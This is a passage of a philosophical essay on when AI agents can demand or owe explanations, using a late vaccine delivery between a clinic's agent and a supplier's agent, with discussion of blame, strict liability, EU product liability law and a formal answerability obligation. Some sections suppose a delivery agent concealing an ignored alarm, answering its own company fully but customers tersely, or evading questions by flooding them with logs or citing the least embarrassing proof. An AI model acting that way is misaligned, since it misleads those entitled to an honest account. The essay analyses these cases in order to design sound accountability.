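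A more serious difficulty is that List uses different standards for responsibility and for rights. He insists that a hurricane does not become responsible for damage just because no human is to blame, so needing someone to hold responsible does not make an entity fit for the role. Yet his argument for rights appeals largely to what companies need in order to function. The clinic's agent does not need its own standing, because it can use the clinic's. List's argument would be stronger for an agent with no principal whose standing it could use, such as the systems he mentions that might evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer or operator.

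### The objection from Brandom

In *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026), Fenoglio denies that language models have any normative standing. Fenoglio relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, and the other participants keep score of what each speaker is committed to and whether the speaker is entitled to it.

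According to Fenoglio, only the human keeps score in an exchange between a person and a language model. He defines this asymmetry by three conditions. Only the person who receives an output enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable for acting on it, and it has standing only if humans take it up, so an output that nobody reads has none. Fenoglio holds that these conditions do not depend on a model's abilities, though a more fluent model makes them easier to forget.

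Some language models have developed conventions among themselves in experiments, but for Fenoglio this does not give them standing, because the conventions are only stable patterns, which become norms if people adopt them. Nor could a model prove its standing by passing a test. To make a commitment, it would have to occupy a position in which others can challenge it, impose sanctions on it and withdraw its entitlements.

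The condition about unread outputs has an odd result. Suppose the clinic's agent questions the delivery agent overnight, finds the answers evasive and gives the next order to another supplier. If nobody reads the messages, the condition implies that they had no standing, even though the supplier lost an order because of them. The lent-standing view makes better sense of this, because the clinic and the supplier agreed beforehand to let such messages count, whether or not anyone reads each one. Fenoglio could perhaps treat that agreement as human uptake in advance, though this would stretch his wording.

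Fenoglio's objection is strongest against the premise that anything able to do an account-taker's work can be an account-taker. If standing is a position in a practice, skill alone is not enough to confer it. But people decide who may hold positions in their practices, and they already let companies hold some. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do the same for artificial systems. His objection therefore applies much more to an agent that claims standing because of its abilities than to one that receives standing by law.

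### Asking and blaming

Blaming the supplier means judging that it did wrong and reacting accordingly, perhaps with anger or by ending the relationship. Asking for an explanation requires less. The clinic does not yet know whether the supplier has a good excuse, and it asks partly to find out. A party might therefore lose its standing to blame and still be entitled to an explanation.

Philosophers who write about standing have mostly discussed standing to blame. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some philosophers try to say what standing is, for instance a power to hold someone responsible, while others look for the conditions under which people lack it. The second approach tends to assume that a blamer without any special fault has standing. That is a natural assumption about people, but whether software can have standing at all is in dispute.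 The conditions therefore apply most easily to an agent with lent standing, because the standing that might be lost is the clinic's.

*A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* lists four conditions that philosophers have proposed. The blame must not be hypocritical, and the blamer must not be involved in the wrong, must have good grounds for believing the other party is blameworthy, and must have some business in the matter. The paper argues that evidence is separate from standing, since someone who asks "Who are you to blame me?" is not asking for proof.

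Suppose the clinic and the supplier have agreed to report any change of plan within ten minutes. The delivery agent failed to report the new route, and the clinic's agent is now enforcing the rule. But the clinic's agent broke the same rule a week earlier, when it took an hour to report that its loading bay was closed.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in *A Unified Account*, observed that the retort "Look who's talking" weakens a critic's power to condemn whether or not the criticism is sound. Fritz and Miller (2021) describe a leading explanation, on which hypocrites lose standing because they violate or implicitly reject the moral equality of persons by applying a standard to others and exempting themselves. Fritz and Miller add that self-blame appears to be a problem for such explanations. Hypocrites presumably ought to blame themselves, and it would be strange if their hypocrisy took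 away their right to do so.

*A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* argues that a hypocrite's blame is objectionable in itself, against the sceptical view that his only fault is failing to blame himself. Its example is a colleague who never answers emails on time and never reproaches himself for it. This is already annoying, but it becomes more annoying when he complains that you were slow to answer him. A sceptic could reply that the complaint only draws attention to his lack of self-criticism, so the example is suggestive but not decisive.

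Even if the clinic's agent has lost its standing to blame, it should still be able to ask for an explanation. Its own lapse did not cancel the ten-minute rule. The delivery agent should explain its silence and may ask about the loading bay in return. If a lapse removed the right to ask, almost any agent with a long history could avoid questions by searching the other side's records for a similar mistake.

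It also matters whose lapse it was. If the clinic told its agent to delay the message about the loading bay, the clinic cannot regain its standing to blame by installing a new agent with a clean record. If the old agent malfunctioned, the clinic may not be a hypocrite. Piovarchy (2024) argues in *Epistemic hypocrisy and standing to blame* that someone who culpably breaks a norm of belief or evidence can lack the standing to blame others who culpably break similar norms. An agent that reports stock levels without checking them could then lack the standing to blame another for an unchecked temperature reading. But this applies only if the agent is culpable, so anyone who denies that software can be culpable must also deny that it can be a hypocrite in this sense.

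To illustrate complicity, Cohen imagined a Nazi officer who orders a subordinate to commit a crime. The officer cannot condemn the subordinate for obeying, although other people can. Cohen thought that such involvement could remove standing even if it was not itself wrong. *A Unified Account* argues instead that involvement matters either because the blamer may have forced the other party to act, which makes that party less responsible, or because it may reveal that the blamer does not care about the values at stake.

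Breaking the same rule does not by itself make the clinic's agent complicit in the delivery agent's silence. It would be involved if, for instance, its late message had caused that day's change of route and left the delivery agent no time to send a warning. The late message would then be an important part of the explanation. A rule that stopped involved parties from asking would make such causes harder to discover.

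*A Unified Account* illustrates the question of whose business a wrong is with the example of Ian, who keeps interrupting his partner. A friend may have to keep quiet about it, while a member of Ian's family could speak up. The paper argues that this limits only the expression of blame. The friend may still be indignant in private, so he has not lost his basic standing to blame.

That distinction makes sense for people but does not help much with software, because other parties encounter an agent's blame only as messages and actions, such as a poor rating or a cancelled order. The question of whose business it is, which *A Unified Account* sets aside, may therefore be the most important one for agents. It is close to the question of scope. The clinic's agent may ask about the late vaccine despite its own lapse, because the delivery is the clinic's business. Another hospital's agent would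 have no right to ask, even with a perfect record.

### A waived claim and a questioned copy

Suppose the clinic's manager forgives the supplier the next morning and drops the matter, but the agent keeps asking for an explanation. Darwall distinguishes two kinds of authority that bear on this case. Individual authority belongs to the wronged party, who may insist on an apology, forgive or let the matter go. Representative authority belongs to every member of the moral community, and the victim cannot waive it for the others. Darwall compares this to the difference between civil and criminal law, where a victim decides whether to sue but not whether the state prosecutes.

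On the persons-only and lent-standing views, the agent must stop because its principal, the clinic, no longer wants an answer. On the own-standing view, the agent could continue if it had a claim that the clinic could not waive. A marketplace might create such a claim by letting any agent ask about medicine that may have spoiled, since the problem concerns other patients too. But the agent would then act more like a public prosecutor than a customer, and few businesses would want a purchasing agent that pursues suppliers they have forgiven. An institution would need a strong reason to grant this power.

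The clinic should also be clear about what it is waiving. It could give up compensation and still want to know what happened.

In another case, the clinic and the supplier use copies of the same agent. The clinic's copy asks why the supplier's copy did not send a warning, although in that position it would almost certainly not have sent one either. *Subjunctive Hypocrisy* (Isserow, 2022) discusses a human version, in which Jack blames Gerald for something Jack has not done but would do in Gerald's situation. Many philosophers think Jack therefore loses his standing to blame Gerald, just as an ordinary hypocrite would. Isserow argues that he should lose it only if he has actually done the wrong himself.

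If Isserow is correct, the clinic's copy may even blame the other, as long as it has not behaved the same way. If she is wrong, it still seems entitled to ask for an explanation, for the same reasons an ordinary hypocrite is. On the lent-standing view, the copies cause no difficulty, because the clinic and the supplier are different parties. On the own-standing view, someone has to decide whether the copies are one agent or two. If they separated only after one of them broke the rule, it is unclear whether both are at fault. The larger worry is the practical one that a copy might accept a bad excuse because it would have found the same excuse convincing.

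### Whether those who ask must also answer

Now suppose the clinic's agent can send questions but keeps no records and always sends the supplier blank replies. Many people would find this unfair and say that whoever may demand explanations must also give them. Several of the arguments above seem to support this reciprocity condition. Darwall holds that a demand presupposes mutual accountability, Löhr requires robots that respond to criticism, and Fenoglio requires participants whom others can challenge.

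The condition is too demanding if taken strictly. A patient may ask a hospital why it leaked her records without owing the hospital an account of how she looks after her own papers. Darwall's sergeant can question the private about things the private could never ask her about. Both have the basic ability to recognise a demand and hold themselves to it, but this does not give them equal rights to question each other. Darwall also allows that people may owe duties to young children and animals, who owe nothing in return. Children and animals cannot press their own claims, but an adult can do it for them. Being owed something therefore does not require the ability to answer for oneself.

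A weaker condition, that somebody must answer for each demand, is more plausible. The supplier should be able to ask why the clinic's agent requested the temperature records, whether it was entitled to them and what it did with them. This would discourage agents from using questions to collect commercial secrets or to burden a rival. It would also let the supplier correct an agent that had misunderstood the contract.

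On the lent-standing view, the clinic can meet this condition for its agent. If the agent cannot explain its question, the clinic's staff can explain it or the clinic can withdraw it. The clinic may need better records than some organisations keep, but its software does not need second-personal competence. The result is the same on the persons-only view, because the clinic was the account-taker from the start.

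An agent with its own standing would have to answer for itself, and there is some support for the idea that it could. Altehenger and Menges, in *The point of blaming AI systems*, argue that blaming an AI system can serve some of the purposes of blaming a person, such as changing its future behaviour. They doubt that blame could serve retribution, because it is hard to see how it would harm the system. They claim only that there is some reason to extend blame to AI, which other reasons might outweigh. They also separate whether blame is useful from whether the system deserves it. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further and argue that AI systems can show the quality of their will in their behaviour, and so can be blameworthy in at least one sense.

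These arguments make the own-standing view more credible, but they do not show that an agent can answer in the way the supplier needs. A system may change its behaviour after criticism without being able to explain why it asked an improper question. It may also have nothing to lose if its explanation is bad. List argues that society should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. If a representative takes on that responsibility, the arrangement starts to resemble lent standing again.

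An agent without a principal has the strongest claim to its own standing, because it can't rely on anyone else's. But no one else can answer for its demands either. Before letting such an agent demand explanations, a marketplace would have to ensure that other participants could question it and that it would lose that right if it refused to answer.

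## Owing an explanation and owing a penalty

When the clinic's agent asks why the vaccine arrived at 16:10, the supplier may owe the clinic an explanation, money, both, or neither. Answerability is the duty to explain, and liability is being open to a penalty or a claim for compensation. With software agents, the two can fall to different parties. They are easy to confuse because in ordinary life the person who has to explain often has to pay as well.

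The philosopher Antony Duff builds a theory of criminal law on this difference in *Answering for Crime* (2007). For Duff, to be responsible is to be answerable for something, to somebody, as the holder of some role. A university teacher has to answer to students, colleagues and the employer for a bad lecture, but can properly tell a stranger on a bus that it is none of their business. Similarly, the supplier answers to the clinic for the delay, as the seller.

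For Duff, answerability is necessary for liability but not sufficient. He illustrates this in a later article, *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), with a driver who admits to damaging somebody's parked car. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an explanation, and can criticise a driver who just shrugs and walks off. The driver may have a justification, such as having swerved to avoid a small boy, which was the right thing to do, or an excuse, such as the steering having failed despite conscientious maintenance. In both cases the driver has to answer for the damage and avoids blame by answering well. A driver with no good answer is liable.

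An answer can fail because it isn't believed or because the reason it gives is too weak. The owner may doubt that there was a boy, or may believe that the driver swerved to avoid a snail but find that reason inadequate. The clinic's agent would have to check for both problems. It could compare the supplier's claim that a bridge was closed with traffic records. It could also accept that the van served a larger customer first but reject that as a reason for being late.

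The supplier might also reply that the order belonged to another company, or that the agent asking does not represent the clinic. Either reply denies that the supplier owes the agent an explanation at all, and the relevant evidence is the contract and the order number, not the route log. It makes sense to settle these objections first, since the supplier shouldn't have to open its records to somebody with no right to see them.

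### Who has to prove what

Duff thinks that once a person has to answer for something, they are presumed liable, and it is up to them to defeat that presumption. The law can introduce the presumption early or late. In an ordinary English prosecution for wounding, the prosecutor first has to prove that the defendant intentionally or recklessly caused the wound. The defendant needs to answer only after that, for example by offering evidence of self-defence.

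The British Food Safety Act 1990 requires the defendant to explain herself much earlier. The prosecutor has to prove only that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food. The shopkeeper can then avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Duff calls this strict answerability. Strict liability is harsher. Under a British drugs law of 1964, a man who reasonably believed that he had baking powder in his pocket was guilty if the powder was in fact a prohibited drug. The law that replaced it in 1971 let a defendant in his position avoid conviction by proving that he had no reason to suspect the truth.

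Strict answerability has an obvious drawback, because an innocent shopkeeper must clear herself or face punishment. But Duff points out that moral life already works this way. Someone who knocks over a vase has to explain, even if a running child pushed them into it.

Strict answerability seems about right for dealings between agents. The clinic can see that the vaccine is late, but the supplier holds the records that would show whether anyone was at fault. Sending those records takes little effort, and nobody risks a criminal conviction. That still leaves open how much the supplier must show. Duff distinguishes a duty to prove that one was not at fault from a lighter duty to offer evidence, which the other side must then rebut. The lighter duty would be fairer to a small courier that can't prove what the temperature was during the twenty minutes its sensor was down.

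### Four versions of the late delivery

Small changes to the vaccine case produce every combination of the two duties.

| What happened | Must the supplier explain? | Must it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash closed the road, and the contract excuses delays from road closures | Yes | No |
| The contract gives an automatic refund for any late delivery and rules out questions about the cause | No | Yes |
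| The dispatcher sent the van to a larger customer first, and nobody warned the clinic | Yes | Yes |
| The clinic paid after the 10:00 deadline, so the supplier no longer owed a delivery by 14:00 | No | No |

The automatic refund is the controversial case, since it makes the supplier liable without making it answerable. Duff denies that someone can be liable without being answerable in criminal law. His example is a pub licensee whom a court could convict because an employee sold drinks after hours, even if she had expressly forbidden it. On his view, the law makes her answerable for the employee's sales, perhaps unreasonably, but leaves her no answer that would prevent a conviction. But he limits the claim to criminal liability and moral blame, and sets aside duties to pay damages or taxes, so it doesn't cover a refund under a contract.

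Strict liability alone does not produce the second row of the table either. Under strict liability, no explanation changes what the supplier owes, but paying a refund does not answer a demand for an explanation. The supplier doesn't have to explain only because the parties also agreed to that. Such a clause is sensible for small sums, where an inquiry would cost more than the refund, but it is unsuitable for vaccine, because the clinic would be paid for each late delivery without ever finding out why deliveries keep arriving late.

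The licensee's position also resembles that of a supplier whose delivery agent ignores its instructions. The supplier still owes an explanation for the delay, but the contract could either hold the supplier liable or excuse it because the agent disobeyed.

### What kind of fault a question looks for

Duff's scheme identifies who must answer to whom. It does not settle what a software agent would need to be like for a question to make sense. The philosopher David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that people use three different ideas of responsibility, and he developed the division in *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015). His terms are narrower than the usual ones:

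- Attributability concerns a person's character, and people respond to it with admiration or disdain.
- Answerability concerns a person's judgment about reasons, and the typical responses are pride and regret.
- Accountability concerns a person's regard for others, and the typical responses are gratitude and anger.

A person can be responsible in some of these three ways but not others. As Talbert (2016) explains in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker thinks that psychopaths deserve disdain for their cruelty, although they cannot properly see other people's interests as reasons. It may be fair to demand that an adult with a mild intellectual disability feel what she has done, even where it would be unfair to criticise her judgment.

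Of the kinds of responsibility Shoemaker describes, answerability fits a delivery agent best. He thinks an answerable person can be asked why they did one thing instead of another, and an agent that compared three routes can at least produce a reply. The reply probably doesn't express a judgment in his sense, because he also requires the ability to see what counted in favour of the rejected option and to regret the choice. Anger at the agent makes even less sense, because Shoemaker thinks an angry person is demanding that the wrongdoer appreciate the victim's perspective, which takes empathy. So the clinic's agent has some reason to ask the delivery agent about alternatives, but little reason to reproach it.

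Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. She treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. She notes that it makes no sense to demand that people justify their height, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause.

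Her distinction is useful for writing questions. The answer to "Why did the refrigeration unit fail?" is a cause, while the answer to "Why did the van keep going after the alarm?" should be a justification. The supplier may owe the clinic both answers, but they require different evidence. Smith adds that a person can be answerable in principle even when nobody is in a position to demand an answer. Her theory therefore doesn't settle who has standing to demand one, and it has to be combined with something like Duff's "to whom".

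Smith and Shoemaker both connect answerability with judgments about reasons. O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, thinks this view misses much of what people ask about. Suppose a woman means to take the number 78 bus at noon. The 78 and the 550 arrive together, and she starts boarding the 550. A bystander who asks why she isn't getting on the 78 is probably pointing out that she is failing to do what she set out to do, not asking her to defend going to town by bus.

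O'Brien calls the requirements for carrying out an action practical standards. People weigh the reasons for and against an action before deciding, but practical standards apply afterwards and are not weighed against one another. Someone making tea, for example, does not weigh boiling the water against reasons not to boil it. A person can decide well and then do the job carelessly, and O'Brien holds that we are answerable for that too.

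The delivery agent may have had an excellent reason to accept the dispatcher's new route and still have failed to send a warning or check the temperature. An account that covered only its reasons would leave out those failures. Questions about execution are also easier to check, because a message was either sent or not, whereas an agent's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. O'Brien's theory does not fit this case perfectly, because her standards come from what the woman herself intends, while the clinic's complaint rests on a deadline in a contract, whatever the agent intended.

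### Asking without the power to punish

The clinic might let its agent question suppliers but let only its staff fine them or cancel orders. Whether such an agent can hold anyone to account depends on whether accountability requires the power to impose sanctions, which is an old dispute.

*The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) distinguishes soft accountability, the ability to demand answers, from hard accountability, which adds consequences. Merely publishing information, such as an average delivery time, is neither. The clinic has soft accountability if it can ask about Tuesday's delivery and get an answer, and hard accountability if it can also fine the supplier.

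Kun, writing in October 2025, would not count the soft kind as accountability. Following Bovens, who treats possible consequences as essential, he writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He argues that users who understand what an AI system did are still weaker than the company behind it, and that only a possible sanction can compel the company to take part, accept a judgment and change the system.

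Kun's own diagram of the process fits this claim less well. It shows accountability as a series of stages, from delegating a task to updating the AI, and some paths go straight from a request or a debate to an update, without any sanction. Since Kun says the real aim is better behaviour in future, these paths would achieve it without the part he calls indispensable. He could reply that the company makes the update because it fears a sanction. That is plausible for a powerful company, but some suppliers might make the update just to keep a customer.

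Chopra and Singh leave sanctions out of their definition of accountability. Joan Feigenbaum and her colleagues, in a 2011 paper on accountability and deterrence online, tied accountability to punishment for breaking a norm. Chopra and Singh object that someone who breaks a norm sometimes deserves a reward, as when a nurse saves a patient in an emergency by giving a prohibited drug. They also regard punishing and rewarding as ways of using accountability, not as parts of it. If a hospital wants to demote a charge nurse who fails to report a free bed, it can make that a second rule alongside the duty to report.

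The nurse example is an objection to definitions that make punishment automatic, but not to Kun's, which requires only that a sanction be possible and allows it to be positive. The point about separate rules is stronger. Such rules let designers give an agent the right to ask for an explanation without also deciding what it may do to those who answer badly.

Lindberg's position lies between these views. As Kun reports it, accountability includes sanctions only for failing to answer or answering inadequately. The supplier would then face a penalty for ignoring the clinic's agent, and any penalty for the late delivery would be a separate matter.

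On Chopra and Singh's view, an agent that may only ask for explanations can exercise the clinic's standing in full. On Lindberg's, somebody must also be able to penalise silence, perhaps a marketplace that suspends suppliers who do not reply. On Kun's, the agent can at most conduct part of the process, and the clinic completes it by deciding on a sanction. Lindberg's arrangement seems the most practical starting point. It is reasonable to trust software to ask questions well before trusting it to impose fines, because a mistaken question wastes only a little of the supplier's time, while a mistaken fine takes its money.

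### The agent answers and its principal pays

The delivery agent may be the only party that knows when the van changed course and what the temperature was, but it owns nothing, so it cannot compensate the clinic. The supplier can pay but may know no more about the journey than the clinic does. A human driver would be in a similar position to the agent, but would have a job and a reputation to lose.

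Some philosophers think that software itself could still be sanctioned. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) reports Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's view that AI systems cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, because they lack the relevant intentional states, but can be accountable, because people can modify or delete them. Modifying the delivery agent might well prevent the next delay, but deleting it would not replace the spoiled vaccine and might destroy the best record of what happened.

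Lechterman also describes Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for things they are not responsible for, including what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact does. On this view, the supplier can be accountable for its delivery agent's actions without being responsible for them.

The division creates a risk for the clinic, because the supplier controls the agent that has to answer. Lechterman cites a finding by Grant and Keohane that the World Bank is very accountable to the governments that authorise it but very unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A delivery agent could easily do the same, giving the supplier full reports and the clinic only a brief, polite reply. The duty to answer should therefore also bind the supplier, so that the supplier breaches it by telling its agent to say nothing.

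In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The ruling did not bind other courts, but it is an early example of a principal having to pay for its software's error.

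### European liability law in December 2026

European law takes the same approach. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, and according to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, a manufacturer must be a natural or legal person. The directive does not make software a legal person, so it cannot make an agent liable.

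The directive imposes liability without fault, but only for damage suffered by natural persons. If a defect in the delivery agent let the vaccine get warm and a patient fell ill as a result, the patient could claim against the company that made the software. The clinic, as an organisation, could not use the directive to recover the price of the spoiled doses and would have to rely on its contract. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves its agent's losses with the client.

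The rule on evidence comes closest to a right to ask. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's note, lists disclosure obligations for litigants among the main changes. According to 24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*, a guide for businesses, courts can order a party to disclose relevant evidence, and presumptions can apply against it if it does not. A court could therefore presume that an agent was defective if its manufacturer withheld the agent's logs.

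This resembles Lindberg's penalty for silence and may be a model for contracts between agents, but it is much narrower than the standing discussed so far. The patient has to bring a court case first, and she then gets evidence rather than an explanation, so a thousand pages of logs might satisfy the court's order and tell her very little.

The directive will also start unevenly across member states, which have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

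A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with AI more directly. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, partly to help people suing over someone's fault obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, but later withdrew it. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps the withdrawal left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many companies contribute to one system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in late October over whether to bring such rules back.

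### Whether honest answers should cost less

If every admission can lead to a bill, the supplier has a reason to make its agent less forthcoming. It could tell the agent to keep fewer records, or to answer only what the contract requires. Even without such instructions, the agent may come to admit less if the supplier keeps adjusting it to reduce costs.

It is hard to make honesty cheaper than concealment just by charging candid account-givers less. Suppose the vaccine got warm because the delivery agent ignored an alarm. If the agent admits this, the supplier owes €5,000 in compensation and a €1,000 penalty. If the agent conceals it, the clinic has a 40 per cent chance of finding out, so the supplier's expected cost is 0.4 × €6,000, or €2,400. Even if the clinic waives the whole penalty in return for honesty, the supplier still pays €5,000. With the penalty waived, honesty becomes cheaper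 only if the parties add a charge of more than €6,500 for discovered concealment, or use checks good enough to raise the chance of discovery above five in six.

The clinic could also reduce the compensation, but it would then be absorbing part of its own loss to reward the supplier's honesty. It has a better reason to reward speed. If the delivery agent reports the alarm on arrival, the clinic can throw the doses away before any patient receives one, and the supplier avoids a much larger claim. A discount for early admissions would reflect that saving, but the clinic would gain nothing by offering one after it has found the evidence.

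Strict liability has a mixed effect on honesty. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* describes a practical argument for it. When prosecutors must prove fault, guilty people who knew the facts plead not guilty and hope the proof fails. If the supplier has to pay regardless of fault, it gains nothing by lying about how careful it was, but it still gains by hiding that the vaccine got warm.

Another option is to stop the clinic from using the agent's answers in a claim for money. The supplier would then have less to fear from a full account, but a clinic with a good claim could lose its best evidence. A narrower rule would separate facts from admissions of fault. The delivery agent would have to hand over its times, temperature readings and messages, and the clinic could use them in any claim. If the agent also wrote that the supplier was to blame, this would help the clinic understand what happened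 but would not count as an admission by the supplier. Motor insurers often similarly advise drivers to exchange details after a crash and leave the question of fault for later.

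## The duty to answer, written as a formal obligation

A contract could simply oblige the delivery agent to answer the clinic's questions, but a program could not do much with such a clause. It would need to know which questions count, how far back they may reach and how soon it has to reply. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, a paper from 2018, put these details into a formula:

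answerable(ag, at, QL, S, δt, rt)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the vaccine case |
|---|---|---|
| ag | The account-giver | The delivery agent |
| at | The account-taker | The clinic's agent |
| QL | The query language, in which questions have to be written | Questions about a numbered order |
| S | The scope | The timing, route and temperature of the clinic's own orders |
| δt | How far back questions may reach | 30 days |
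| rt | The time allowed for a reply | 15 minutes |

The parties may agree on the query language and the scope, or one side may impose them. The formula stands for a conditional obligation, which applies to every question q:

- Condition: PREV(ask(at, ag, q)) ∧ in_scope(q, QL, S)
- Resulting obligation: O(valid_reply(ag, at, q, S, δt) < now + rt)

In words, whenever the account-taker has just asked an in-scope question in the query language, the account-giver is obliged to send a valid reply before the time limit. PREV picks out the action that has just happened, O marks an obligation, and "now" is the moment when the conditions became true. One could also write this as a commitment. A question would detach it, a valid reply in time would discharge it, and silence would violate it.

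The condition does not require that anything has gone wrong. The clinic's agent could ask at 13:00 why the van was heading away from the clinic, an hour before the supplier broke its promise. It could also ask about the temperature without first proving that the vaccine got warm, which the life cycle of a commitment did not provide for. But the formula does not limit the number of questions. A thousand questions in one minute would create a thousand obligations, each due within 15 minutes, so a real contract would need a cap.

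### Three questions about one delivery

At 10:00, three days after the late delivery, the clinic's agent asks who ordered the change of route. The question is in scope, and the 30-day window includes the delivery, so the delivery agent owes a valid reply before 10:15. It could name the dispatcher and cite the message it received at 12:30. Sending the same reply at 10:20 would break its obligation, even though the reply would be complete and true.

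On day 40, the clinic's agent asks the same question again. Under the formula, the delivery agent still has to reply within 15 minutes, because the 30-day limit is part of the definition of a valid reply, not of the condition that triggers the duty. But it has to reply only on the basis of days 10 to 40. If nothing from those days bears on the route, "no answer" is a valid reply. If the delivery agent reviewed the incident on day 12 to prepare an insurance claim, that reasoning falls inside the window, and the agent may have to give an answer.

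The third question, also on day 3, is which customer the van visited first. Other customers' names are out of scope, so the delivery agent does not have to reply, even to refuse. If it stays silent, the clinic's agent cannot tell whether the silence is permitted, a breach or the result of a lost message. To avoid this, the contract could require the reply "out of scope" within the same 15 minutes. The two sides might still disagree about whether a question was in scope, and the formula does not specify who decides.

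### What counts as a valid reply

The obligation leaves the meaning of "valid reply" to the two parties' common understanding, but Cranefield and colleagues propose one definition. They treat the trace as a set of facts and a question as a statement with blanks, such as "X ordered the change of route for order 88". An answer fills in the blanks. The full trace has to include the agent's successful actions, its failed plans and actions, and the options it considered and rejected.

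To test a reply, one first removes everything from the trace that is too old, out of scope or irrelevant to the question. Call what remains R. The definition has two clauses:

- If R does not support any answer, "no answer" is a valid reply.
- If R supports an answer, a valid reply consists of that answer and a set of reasons taken from R, such that the rest of R no longer supports the answer without them.

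Here σ stands for the values that fill the blanks, and ⊨ means that the facts on the left prove the statement on the right. The second clause requires that R ⊨ σ(q), that R divides into *reasons* and *rest*, and that *rest* ⊭ σ(q).

The first clause is stricter than it looks because R comes from everything the agent's reasoning contained, including what the agent did not keep. A delivery agent that deleted the dispatcher's message therefore cannot validly reply "no answer" when asked about the route. But the clinic would find it hard to detect this breach because it has never seen the full trace.

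Strangely, the second clause requires an agent to cite every record that proves the answer on its own. Suppose the clinic's agent asks when the vaccine arrived, and R contains two records that each prove it was 16:10, a signed receipt and the log of the van's door sensor. If the delivery agent cites only the receipt, the reply is invalid because the door log, which is in the rest of R, still proves the answer. The agent has to cite both records, although most people would be satisfied with the receipt.

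If the delivery agent sends the whole of R, nothing is left over to prove the answer, so the reply is valid. How serious this problem is depends on how much the agent can remove as irrelevant, and Cranefield and colleagues leave open whether anyone can define relevance. If nobody can, R is the whole trace for the last 30 days, and the delivery agent could meet its obligation by replying "16:10" and attaching 40,000 log entries.

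The definition therefore lets an agent evade a demand by flooding the account-taker with entries. A human would rarely have time to read such a reply, as Cranefield and Oren later acknowledged, and even an agent that could read it would have to work out which entries matter. *LEDGER* (2026), which presents a tool for linking an agent's claims to their evidence, starts from the same difficulty. A list of events may show what happened without showing which events bear on a particular conclusion, and reconstructing those links by hand takes more work the longer the session.

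A valid reply can also contain too little, because its reasons have to be necessary for the answer but not sufficient. Suppose two facts together prove that the vaccine got warm. A sensor read 11 °C at 15:00, and that sensor was in the vaccine compartment. The delivery agent could admit that the vaccine got warm and cite only the sensor's position, because the proof fails without it. If three alarms went off and the clinic's agent asks which one did, naming any of the three with suitable reasons is also a valid reply. The clinic's agent would have to ask for the complete list.

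One repair is to require that the reasons prove the answer by themselves and that no smaller part of them does. The receipt alone would then be enough, while the 40,000 entries and the position of the sensor would not qualify. But an account-giver with several independent proofs could choose which one to give, and would probably pick the least embarrassing. If a traffic service and the supplier's dispatcher had both warned the delivery agent of a delay, the agent could cite the traffic service and never mention the dispatcher. The original definition, despite its oddities, makes the agent reveal at least part of each proof.

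### How little an agent may keep

The delivery agent has to answer as if it had the full trace, but it doesn't have to store the full trace. Cranefield and colleagues describe what it may discard with a projection function, which is a rule for reducing a trace to a smaller record. If τ is a trace and f the projection function for scope S, then for every question in scope, every possible trace and every possible answer:

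the part of τ relevant to q and S ⊨ σ(q) ⟺ the part of f(τ) relevant to q ⊨ σ(q)

The smaller record must support exactly the same answers as the full trace, without losing any or adding false ones.

Suppose the van's thermometer takes a reading every ten seconds from 11:00 to 16:10, for a total of 1,860. If the clinic may ask only whether the vaccine ever rose above 8 °C, the agent can keep the highest reading and discard the rest. If the clinic may also ask how long the vaccine stayed above 8 °C, the agent must record that duration too. If the clinic may ask for the temperature at any given minute, the agent has to keep far more readings. The average would not answer any of these questions, since it could be 5 °C even if the vaccine spent an hour at 12 °C.

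An agent can pass this test and still be unable to give a valid reply, because the projection function has to preserve answers but not reasons. An agent that kept only the highest reading could truthfully say that the vaccine never rose above 8 °C, but it could not cite the individual readings, which the second clause requires. An agent that kept the receipt and discarded the door log would have the same problem with the time of arrival. The parties could agree to accept summaries as reasons, or they could make the agent store the reasons too, which would lose much of the saving.

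The designer also has to choose the projection function before anyone asks a question. If the clinic and the supplier widen the scope in March, the delivery agent may be unable to answer the new questions about February. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes the same limit. If an agent did not record where its information came from, a later audit can examine its current memory but not how a past action came about.

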